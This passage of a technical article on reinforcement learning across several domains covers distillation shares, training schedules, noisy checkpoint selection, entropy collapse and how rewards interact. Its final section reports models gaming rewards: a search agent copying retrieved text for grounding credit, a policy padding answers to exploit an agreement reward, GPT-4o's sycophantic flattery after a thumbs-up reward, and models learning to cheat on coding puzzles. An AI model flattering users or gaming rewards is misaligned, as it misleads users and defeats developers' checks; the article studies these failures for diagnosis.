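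The reasoning behind the two stages is convincing, but NVIDIA's account doesn't include a single-stage run for comparison. It also doesn't explain why some domains decline after an early peak. The cause may be interference from other teachers, habits the student copies from its teachers that don't help on the benchmarks, or both.

### Choosing shares for the teachers

NVIDIA fixed its teacher shares in advance for each stage. Hua and colleagues instead adjusted them according to how much the student still had to learn. If $B$ is the student's score before distillation, $T$ the teacher's score and $s$ the student's recent average, the share of the gap that the student has closed is

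$$\rho = \frac{s - B}{T - B}$$

Each task gets a weight of $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the initial gap between student and teacher that the student has closed. This term is 0 once the student has overtaken the teacher, and 0.05 is added so that no task disappears. The software turns the weights into probabilities and keeps each between 10 and 40 per cent. For Marketplace, the student started at 0.444 and the teacher scored 0.838. When the student reaches 0.641, half the gap is closed and the weight has fallen from 1.05 to 0.55. This sampler doesn't keep adding prompts to a domain in which the teacher also does badly, as one based only on success rates would.

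The results don't show that adapting the shares helped much. Without CaSiNo, whose teacher was only 0.001 better than the student, adaptive shares averaged 0.597 and equal shares 0.594, a difference smaller than the spread of at least 0.015 between repeated tests. With CaSiNo, adaptive shares did worse than equal shares, at 0.578 against 0.595.

After 60 steps, the best distilled model had closed 93 per cent of the gap to its teachers on average, and it beat the specialists on Deal-or-No-Deal and Calendar. It averaged 0.597, below the best sequential run's 0.627, but that run's entire lead came from Calendar. Both models averaged 0.604 on the other five tasks. The distilled model also scored slightly higher than the random-order run, so distillation is attractive when the developer doesn't know a good order.

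### Comparing the four schedules

None of these studies compares all four schedules on one model with one budget. The pairwise results don't point to a single winner. In *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training scored about the same as distilled specialists for 58 per cent of the GPU hours. Sequential training beat joint training clearly in *OMNI-THINKER*, but barely in the test by Liang and colleagues. The practical differences are easier to judge:

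| Schedule | Cost | Transfer data needed beforehand | Adding a domain | Risk of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | One run, but fast domains may wait for slow ones | None | Easy to add, but every other share shrinks | Low for domains in the mixture |
| Adaptive sampling | One run, with more rollouts in slow or weak domains | None, only running counts | Set a target share or let the sampler choose | Low, unless strong domains get too few prompts |
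| One after another | A full stage for each domain | Optional, at the cost of one extra run per domain | Add a stage, then retest every earlier domain | Highest, because practice stops after each stage |
| Distilled specialists | A full run for each specialist, then a short final stage | None, though teacher scores help to set shares | Train one specialist and repeat the final stage | Moderate, and a frozen copy can reduce it |

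How much compute distillation takes depends on whether the developer already has specialist models. Hua and colleagues needed six specialists to measure transfer before they could choose an order. Distilling those specialists then took 60 steps, while the sequential run was allowed up to 1,200 additional steps. For a developer who starts with no specialists, joint training is the better default because it takes less compute. Training the domains in sequence makes most sense when they need very different settings or take very different amounts of time to check, and when the developer has the resources to test every earlier domain after each stage.

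## Reading learning curves and entropy by domain

The main curve for a training run on several domains is usually the average reward, which can rise while the model gets worse in one domain. Suppose a run gains 6 points in mathematics and 3 in code but loses 6 in instruction following. The average rises by 1 point, which looks like slow, steady progress.

The average reward can also rise when no domain has improved. If the policy earns 0.8 on function calls and 0.2 on logic puzzles, an even mixture averages 0.5. If function calls finish faster and so make up 80 per cent of the batch, the average rises to 0.68, although the policy hasn't changed.

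### What to record

Developers can avoid both mistakes by tagging every rollout with its domain and logging each part of the reward before the software adds the parts together. For each domain, seven quantities are worth a curve of their own:

| Quantity | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Training reward | Each component separately, before weighting and before the software drops any groups |
| Held-out accuracy | On fixed prompts that the policy never trains on, with the same template and settings every time |
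| Entropy | Averaged over the tokens of the answers |
| Answer length | Separately for correct and wrong answers |
| Truncated answers | The share that reach the token limit |
| KL divergence | The distance from the starting model |
| Zero-variance groups | All-correct and all-wrong groups separately |

A domain's learning curve depends on whether rewards are logged before or after filtering. If the software discards zero-variance groups, a domain that the policy has nearly mastered contributes only groups with at least one mistake. With groups of 16 and the same pass rate on every prompt, a rise in that pass rate from 90 to 99 per cent appears as a rise from 88 to 93 per cent in the filtered rewards.

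A rise in truncated answers can look like a loss of skill. Suppose the policy solves 60 per cent of the problems on which it finishes its answer, and gets no reward when it runs out of tokens. If the truncated share grows from 5 to 20 per cent, measured accuracy drops from 57 to 48 per cent. A higher token limit might restore it.

### How much of a curve is noise

A score from $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true accuracy. At 50 per cent accuracy, the score from one pass over the 30 problems of an AIME test has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gain of 6 points between two checkpoints could easily be noise.

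Choosing the best checkpoint makes this worse, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The last column below shows how far the best of ten equally good checkpoints would exceed their true accuracy on average, if their errors were independent:

| Questions | Standard error | 95 per cent margin | Average luck of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | ±17.9 | 14.0 |
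| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 7.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 2.4 |

Verma had this problem with his search agent. He first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, and the best one scored 66.7 per cent on TriviaQA and 41.7 per cent on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6 and 35.0 per cent.

He now treats 500 questions as the minimum for choosing a checkpoint and says this is enough to detect a difference of 5 points. That is slightly optimistic, because both scores have sampling error. For two independent scores from 500 questions each, the margin on the difference is ±6.2 points. Comparing the checkpoints question by question is more precise. If their results differ on only 10 per cent of the same 500 questions, the margin is about ±2.8 points.

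Sampling many answers per question also helps, but it reduces only the noise from randomness in the answers. An average over 64 attempts at each of 30 problems measures performance on those problems well but gives little information about performance on another 30. A large test doesn't help either if its settings change. Two of Verma's evaluations, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8 and 23.1 per cent for what should be the same model, and he hasn't found out why.

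With several domains, developers also have to define the "best" checkpoint before they look at the curves. One reasonable rule is to rule out checkpoints where any domain has dropped by more than its margin of error, choose the one with the highest average from the rest, and report its score on questions that weren't used to choose it. Choosing by the average alone would mean accepting the 6-point loss in instruction following.

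### What entropy measures

Held-out tests are expensive, so developers also watch quantities that they can compute from the training rollouts at almost no cost. The most studied is *token entropy*, which measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

in units called nats. When the policy gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats. When both have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.693.

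The logged entropy is an average over many tokens, most of which are nearly certain. If 90 per cent of tokens have an entropy of 0.056 and 10 per cent have 0.693, the average is 0.12. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), the uncertain tokens include words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", and models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high. A small fall in the average could therefore come from the few tokens at which the policy chooses between approaches.

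The healthy level of entropy varies by domain, model and set-up. A line of algebra often has one sensible continuation, while a story can continue in many ways, so the same value could mean healthy variety in mathematics and repetitive writing in fiction. Starting levels also differ greatly between models and set-ups. One run described below started at 2.4 nats and another at 0.188. Developers should therefore compare a domain's entropy with its own earlier values on the same prompts.

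### Collapse and explosion

In *entropy collapse*, entropy falls so low that the policy writes nearly the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning tends to cause this because the update makes successful answers more probable. The policy then writes fewer alternatives, finds fewer new solutions and reinforces the same answers again. As the rollouts in a group become more alike, more groups have zero reward variance and training slows down.

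*Entropy explosion* is the opposite of collapse. The policy spreads its probability over so many tokens that its answers become incoherent. This often results from adding an entropy bonus to the training objective to prevent collapse.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied entropy collapse in 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, that they trained on mathematics or code. Without entropy control, every model followed the same pattern. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73 per cent of the total entropy loss and 76 per cent of the total gain in accuracy. After 800 updates, both figures were above 90 per cent, so the last two thirds of the run added little accuracy.

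They found that a simple formula fits the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and entropy:

$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data, but three different training algorithms gave the same curve. With invented values of $a = 20$ and $b = 70$, accuracy is 33.6 per cent at an entropy of 0.6 and 47.9 per cent at 0.1. At zero entropy, accuracy is $b - a$, or 50 per cent, so a run that has reached 0.1 has only 2.1 points left to gain.

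Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code.

Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trading entropy for reward, but the fit alone doesn't establish this. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve will connect them whether or not one causes the other. The researchers acknowledge that others have seen different patterns with other models and training data, and that the formula may not be universal.

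### Why entropy falls

The paper's explanation of the fall is on firmer ground, because it follows from the mathematics of the update. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. For an idealised policy in which every logit can change independently, and an update that adds $\eta$ times each token's advantage $A$ to its logit, the change in entropy is approximately

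$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\ln p,\ A)$$

When probable tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises when rarer tokens have the higher advantages.

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.500. Let their advantages be 0.5 and −2, which average to zero under the policy. The covariance is 0.55, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.055. The actual update changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16 and lowers the entropy by 0.056. Reversing the signs of the advantages changes the probabilities to 0.76 and 0.24 instead and raises the entropy by 0.054.

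Cui and colleagues measured both sides of this relation while training Qwen2.5-7B. They used a slightly different version of the covariance, calculated for whole answers, which closely followed the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was larger for easy prompts, where the policy's most probable answers are usually right. If this also holds between domains, training on a domain that the policy already does well in will lower entropy faster than training on a hard one.

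The effect is very uneven across tokens. At the first step, the covariance term averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent.

### Remedies

The traditional remedy is a fixed entropy bonus. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. A KL penalty that held the policy near the starting model also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy.

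Their own two methods act only on tokens with a high covariance term, which they calculate for each token as

$$(\ln p_i - \text{mean of } \ln p)\times(A_i - \text{mean of } A)$$

with both means taken over the batch. *Clip-Cov* picks a random 0.02 per cent of all tokens from those with values between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* takes the tokens with the highest values, 0.2 per cent of them for the smaller model and 0.02 per cent for the larger, and penalises changes to their probabilities.

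The comparison below also includes Clip-Higher, a change to GRPO's clipping that comes from DAPO. It raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which gives rare tokens with a positive advantage more room to grow. The averages are calculated from the scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 32B on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
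| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 |

The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 1.3 points and put KL-Cov slightly ahead on the smaller model as well. With either set of averages, both methods beat GRPO, and by much more on the larger model.

More entropy isn't necessarily better. Cui and colleagues could raise or lower entropy by adjusting their methods, but they found no relation between the level they set and the model's performance.

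### Later tests and objections

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model can improve without losing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with an entropy bonus that applies only while entropy is below its starting level. The bonus's coefficient grows at every step below that level and shrinks at every step above it. Entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around the starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, while accuracy in the run without the bonus levelled off early and ended lower.

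So the formula from Cui and colleagues describes what happens when nobody intervenes, not a limit on what the model can learn. The result also suggests that the problem with the traditional bonus was its fixed size.

Jin and colleagues then checked whether entropy can be used as a proxy for accuracy. The table gives rank correlations between entropy and test scores during training. A value of 1 means the two always rise and fall together, and −1 means they always move in opposite directions. *Avg@64* is the average accuracy over 64 attempts at each problem, and *Pass@64* is the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts.

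| Test | Domain | Avg@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | Mathematics | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | Mathematics | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 0.63 | −0.32 |

In a model trained only on mathematics, average accuracy tended to rise in code and fall in instruction following as entropy fell. Falling entropy would therefore have been a misleading measure of progress in instruction following. The correlations don't show that entropy caused either change, because any two quantities that move steadily during training will be correlated.

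Jin and colleagues also found that Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse in their runs and even raised entropy. Training on fewer problems, or on problems more similar to each other, lowered it. With more updates per batch of rollouts, entropy fell faster under ordinary clipping and rose faster under Clip-Higher.

Researchers report different results with Clip-Higher. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, it raised entropy and helped at first, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. In Verma's runs, it only delayed collapse. The models, tasks and number of updates per batch differed, so developers can't assume that a setting from someone else's run will keep entropy stable in theirs.

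### What pass@k adds

*Pass@k*, which the Pass@64 column reports for $k=64$, is a more direct test of whether a policy still explores. It is the probability that the policy solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, averaged over a set of problems. If the policy solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves that problem at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

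A policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, 50 per cent, as one that solves every problem half of the time. However, their pass@64 scores are 50 per cent and almost 100 per cent, respectively. The difference matters for further training because the first policy produces only zero-variance groups and the second produces almost none.

A rising average with a falling pass@k therefore suggests that the policy is becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve while losing the ability to solve others. Jin and colleagues saw this when they made more updates from each batch. Training reward rose and average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than 1 point, but pass@64 fell on both those tests and the tests from other domains. They suspect overfitting.

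Pass@k is useless when answers are easy to guess, as on a four-option test, where 64 random guesses will almost certainly include the right one. Verifier errors have a similar effect. If a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers, a policy that can't solve a problem will still appear to solve it in 99.9 per cent of sets of 64 attempts.

### Entropy carries over between domains

Most entropy research uses one domain at a time, but *OMNI-THINKER* compares several. Li and colleagues used entropy to explain why their predictions about the order of domains were sometimes wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each domain separately and measured the change in entropy on all of them. Training on mathematics or code lowered entropy on every domain, and training on creative writing raised it. The change depended mostly on the training domain, not on how similar it was to the domain being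 measured.

They suggest that training affects the whole model like a change in *temperature*, a sampling setting that makes probabilities more even when high and more extreme when low. At a temperature of 1.2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.76 and 0.24. At 0.1, the more likely token becomes almost certain. On this account, writing should come last because it benefits from the lower entropy that training on mathematics and code produces, while the model does worse on general questions if it trains on them after writing.

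To test this, Li and colleagues imitated the effect of earlier training by changing the temperature during training on a single domain:

| Training domain | Temperature | Mathematics | Code | General questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.5 | 29.6 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
| General questions | 1.0 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 63.0 |
| General questions | 1.2 | 54.8 | 26.6 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
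| Writing | 1.0 | 55.6 | 30.1 | 42.0 | 78.3 |
| Writing | 0.1 | 57.8 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 82.5 |

The result for writing fits the explanation well. The lower temperature raised the writing score by 4.2 points and closed most of the gap to the best ordered run, which scored 84.2. The result for general questions is less convincing, because a score of 13.9 is far below that of the untrained model. A temperature of 1.2 seems to have made the run fail, and there is no evidence that training on writing raises entropy by a comparable amount. The paper calls its discussion of entropy mostly qualitative and says that a direct measurement of the temperature effect is missing.

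If the effect is real, the mixture of domains will affect entropy in every domain. Adding mathematics could make a model's stories more repetitive even if the number of writing prompts stays the same. Opposite effects could also cancel out in the overall entropy curve of a joint run, which is another reason to log entropy by domain.

### Collapse in both directions

The experiments by Joarder and colleagues show why it isn't enough to watch for falling entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without reference answers, using their agreement and confidence rewards separately and together.

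With the confidence reward alone, entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats within 60 steps, and answers shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. Accuracy peaked at around the same time and then fell to zero. Entropy was a useful warning sign here because it had already collapsed while the scores still looked good.

With the agreement reward alone, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 71.8 per cent to zero between steps 120 and 140, while entropy and answer length rose. The policy had learned to write long texts that ended in the same answer, which earns the full reward even if the answer is wrong. Joarder and colleagues say that entropy rose after the collapse, so it would not have given an early warning.

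When the run with both rewards eventually collapsed, GSM8K accuracy fell just as abruptly, from 56.6 to 1.1 per cent in 20 steps. A developer who tested only every 100 steps could have missed the start of either drop. The choice of test also matters. The run with both rewards kept 64 per cent of its peak score on MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, so a developer who used only that test would have seen a decline but not a collapse.

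KL-Cov prevented the combined run from collapsing. But a run with correct reference answers kept 98 per cent of its peak GSM8K score without KL-Cov, and adding KL-Cov to such a run improved results only modestly. The flawed rewards were therefore the main problem in these experiments, and entropy control limited the damage they caused. Each result comes from a single run.

### Five versions of a search agent

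Verma describes fixing entropy problems on a small budget while training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. The run did not crash, and the reward could look flat but acceptable.

The second and third versions added a fixed entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was small and exploded when it was large. Verma concludes that no fixed coefficient is stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. Cui and colleagues found a stable setting in their own runs, so Verma's conclusion is too general, but it is consistent with the success of the self-adjusting bonus.

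The fourth version used Clip-Higher and collapsed later than the first. The fifth added Clip-Cov, with the original paper's settings, and held entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 up to step 750. Verma first reported that entropy had settled at 0.73, but corrected this after later data showed it still falling slowly.

He argues that the slow fall even helped, because accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA between steps 500 and 750. If these scores come from his small validation sets of about 36 questions, as the other results at step 750 do, the gains amount to about three more correct answers on Natural Questions and two more on TriviaQA.

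His other runs show that entropy alone can be misleading. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. Other runs improved while entropy was low. One run with Clip-Cov did well at first, but its answers later got shorter and shorter until the run failed.

### Patterns, causes and checks

Except for those in *OMNI-THINKER*, the entropy experiments above trained on one domain at a time, so how well these diagnoses apply to a mixture of domains is partly a guess. The last column gives the basis for each diagnosis.

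| Pattern in one domain | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises, held-out accuracy falls | The policy exploits the reward, or it has overfitted the training prompts | Have a different grader score the high-reward training answers. If they fail, suspect the reward. If they pass, suspect overfitting | Experiments for the causes, practitioners' experience for the check |
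| Average score rises, this domain's score falls | Interference from other domains, or a change in answer format | Repeat the test with a second prompt template | Controlled experiments |
| Entropy falls, accuracy and pass@k hold or rise | Ordinary learning | Keep measuring pass@k | Experiments in mathematics |
| Entropy falls, accuracy stalls | Collapse, or the policy has mastered the prompts | Measure pass@k on harder prompts, and count all-wrong groups | Experiments by Jin and colleagues for the link with pass@k, inference for the check |
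| Entropy and answer length fall sharply | The reward favours confidence or brevity, or the policy has dropped needless reasoning | Test held-out accuracy, and read answers for a repeated template | Single runs by Joarder and colleagues |
| Entropy rises, accuracy falls | The entropy bonus is too large, or the policy exploits the reward | Restart from an earlier checkpoint without the bonus. If accuracy falls again, suspect the reward | Experiments for the causes, inference for the check |
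| Accuracy falls, truncated answers increase | The token limit is too low, or the policy has started to ramble | Repeat the test with a higher limit | Arithmetic and practitioners' experience |
| Zero-variance groups increase | Mastery, excessive difficulty or a broken verifier | Separate all-correct from all-wrong groups, then run the reference answers through the verifier | GRPO's formula |
| One checkpoint scores far above its neighbours | Luck, or a real peak | Retest it and its neighbours on a larger set of new questions | Statistics, and Verma's experience |

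## Unintended behaviour when rewards interact

A reward can pass every check on its own and still cause trouble when the policy trains on other rewards too. The published cases fall into four groups:

- The policy gets better at earning an easy reward and worse at earning a hard one.
- A new reward weakens an older one that kept a fault in check.
- Two rewards favour behaviour that one answer can't combine.
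- A habit that earns reward in one domain spreads to others.

Some of these causes are much better established than others. In a few cases, researchers trained the same model with and without the suspected reward. In others, the developer noticed the behaviour in a finished model and then inferred the most likely cause.

### A search agent with five rewards

The search agent that Verma trained shows how easy rewards can displace a hard one. At first, he added four extra terms directly to the reward for correctness:

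$$R = F_1 + w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_r\,d - w_a\,m$$

$F_1$ measures how closely the words of the final answer match the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The grounding term $g$ measures how much of the answer's wording comes from the passages the agent retrieved. The other three terms are penalties for tool calls ($c$), duplicate queries ($d$) and malformed calls ($m$).

At step 500, the agent's answers to held-out questions matched the reference exactly about 26.8 per cent of the time. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9 per cent, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure was about 88 per cent. The run collapsed at step 1,302, as answers hit the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit probably wasn't the main cause.

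Verma's timeline gives about one query per question at step 1,000, although he writes that the agent learned to search a lot. The timeline fits the reward formula better, because an agent that searches once and copies something from the results earns the grounding reward and avoids most of the search penalty, whether or not the answer is right. Such an agent would also do badly on questions that need several searches. In an earlier run, Verma had raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 points just by letting the agent take four turns.

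The 6.9-point fall in accuracy could be due to chance if the averages come from Verma's early tests. Those tests used about 36 questions in each of six datasets, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points on the difference.

### What the gate fixed

Verma's solution was to multiply the four extra terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_r\,d - w_a\,m\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

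The gate is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Here is an invented group of four rollouts, with a grounding weight of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1 per search:

| Rollout | Grounding | Searches | Plain sum | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.32 | 0.93 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, copied from a passage | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.5 |
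| Wrong, after a thorough search | 0.4 | 3 | −0.1 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, from memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.66 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the plain sum, the update reinforces the copied answer and discourages the thorough search most. The gate removes both effects, but it also removes the penalties from wrong answers. So when every answer in a group is wrong, an agent that searched 20 times scores the same as one that searched once.

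Verma later trained an agent without the gate. Its results declined, which supports his claim that the gate helps, but it didn't collapse, so the missing gate can't fully explain the collapse at step 1,302. The later run probably also used Clip-Cov, the entropy control described above, which may have prevented a collapse.

Verma reports that the finished agent scored 61.1 per cent on TriviaQA and 33.3 per cent on Natural Questions. He gives the same figures for a run in which he was testing a new description of the search tool, so the scores don't show how much the gate helped.

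### When the agent searched too much

Removing the extra rewards caused the opposite problem. An agent trained on $F_1$ alone made more and more searches without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

He concludes that the search penalty exists to prevent this. However, that run removed all four extra terms at once, so any of them could have made the difference. The runs that would separate them are incomplete:

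| Term removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grounding | The run ran out of memory at about step 618 |
| Search penalty | Verma paused it at about step 250 |
| Penalty for duplicate queries | Still waiting to run |

Verma attributes the collapse to the policy continuing to learn from the other rewards after one stops giving a signal. This is plausible, because answers in a group can all have the same $F_1$ but still differ in grounding or cost. However, what the policy learns from those groups may not be useful.

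Six runs restarted from the checkpoint at step 500, before accuracy fell, would show which term lowered it. One run would keep the plain sum, four would each drop one of the extra terms, and one would add the gate. Each would need testing on at least 500 questions per dataset. Verma's evidence all comes from one small model, trained through a small set of added parameters, so the effects may differ in larger models.

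### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

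OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks a model update became sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

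Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, but we can calculate the effect for GRPO. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation within a group, the standard deviation of their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. GRPO divides by this larger number, so the old reward's contribution to the advantage falls by about 29 per cent.

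Changes can also be harmless separately and harmful together without interacting in any complicated way. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.3 more than a flattering one under the existing rewards, and that two changes each reduce this lead. Training favours flattery once the lead is negative:

| Changes in the run | Lead if each change costs 0.2 | Lead if each change costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
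| Only the first | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Only the second | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both | −0.1 | −0.5 |

If each change lowers performance by 0.2, testing them one at a time reveals nothing wrong, but removing either from the combined run fixes the problem. If each lowers it by 0.4, removing one doesn't fix the problem, but testing either alone reveals it. Developers therefore need to test each change both by adding it to the old model and by removing it from the new one.

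### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

That trial was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users rate flattering answers highly, flattery raises both the reward and the trial's results, so it looks like an improvement.

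OpenAI could compare the new model with the previous one, so there is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the change. But OpenAI inferred which part of the update was responsible. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and doesn't describe a training run with one reward removed.

Two extra training runs would have tested OpenAI's explanation that the thumbs-up reward weakened the primary reward's influence. One would leave out the thumbs-up reward, and the other would keep it but give the primary reward enough weight to restore its former influence. If both runs produced a less sycophantic model, OpenAI's explanation would be right. If only the first did, the problem would be the feedback itself rather than the weakened primary reward. Comparing the runs would require a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI said it would add to its release process.

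### Strict instructions and pleasing answers

Suppose a user asks for an explanation in under 50 words. A program that counts words accepts only answers under that limit, but a reward model may give a higher score to a fuller answer of 200 words, in which case no answer can earn the top score from both.

Yang and colleagues give strict instruction following and human preference as an example of two domains that conflict. They trained instruction following first because that training could make conversation worse.

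Their results also show that the two goals are compatible, even though the rewards for them conflict. The model scored 83.1 per cent on IFBench after the instruction-following stage, and the finished model still scored 82.9. The finished model averaged 83.5 on the conversation test ArenaHard v2, compared with 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA trained from the same base.

The damage also depends on whether the model reasons before answering, so the conversation reward alone doesn't explain it. When Yang and colleagues ran conversation training using answers both with and without a reasoning section, the model learned faster and some scores improved slightly, but instruction following got so much worse that later training couldn't fully restore it. They therefore used only answers with reasoning.

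Long training runs on instruction following also made the policy use far more tokens than the constraints required. The researchers gave no reward to answers that hit the length limit, and in the conversation stage they added a bonus for concision that only good answers could earn.

The scores after each stage show that training on one goal can harm the other. The rewards may have caused this harm, but the prompts also differed between stages. A cleaner comparison would start three runs from the same checkpoint and use the same set of prompts, all containing checkable instructions. One run would use only the instruction checker, one only the reward model, and one both. A fourth could use a reward model that also receives the checker's result as input. If the conflict disappeared in that run, the likely cause would be the original reward model's failure to detect broken instructions.

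Developers can look for this kind of conflict before training. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues use reward models to judge whether each training example helps with every goal. A simple version for instruction following is to collect pairs of answers in which only one obeys the instruction, and count how often the reward model scores the other higher. If it often does, training on both that reward model and a reward for following instructions will push the policy in opposite directions.

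### Goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose.

The first clue was that Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average answer in the other styles. ChatGPT was instructed to use playful language in the Nerdy personality, which explains some of the difference.

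OpenAI then compared training rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts on the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the rollouts that mentioned them. This is good evidence that the reward encouraged these mentions under the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under those instructions, so it doesn't explain why goblins also appeared in other answers. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit had spread from the first setting to the second.

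That is plausible given how language models compute probabilities. If training adds a constant $\delta$ to a word's logit in every context, it multiplies the word's odds by $e^{\delta}$ in each one. An increase of 0.69 would roughly double a rare word's probability, from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100 in one context and from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000 in another. But any other reward or training data that raised the word's logit across contexts would produce the same pattern.

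### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through its training data. A reward makes a phrase more common in the policy's answers, and developers reuse some of those answers to train later models, which then start with the habit and use the phrase more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5, along with similarly overused references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

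*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies how models learn to cheat on number puzzles that they solve by writing code. It finds that even a trace of cheating in the example answers can lead to cheating during later reinforcement learning in models that otherwise didn't learn to cheat.

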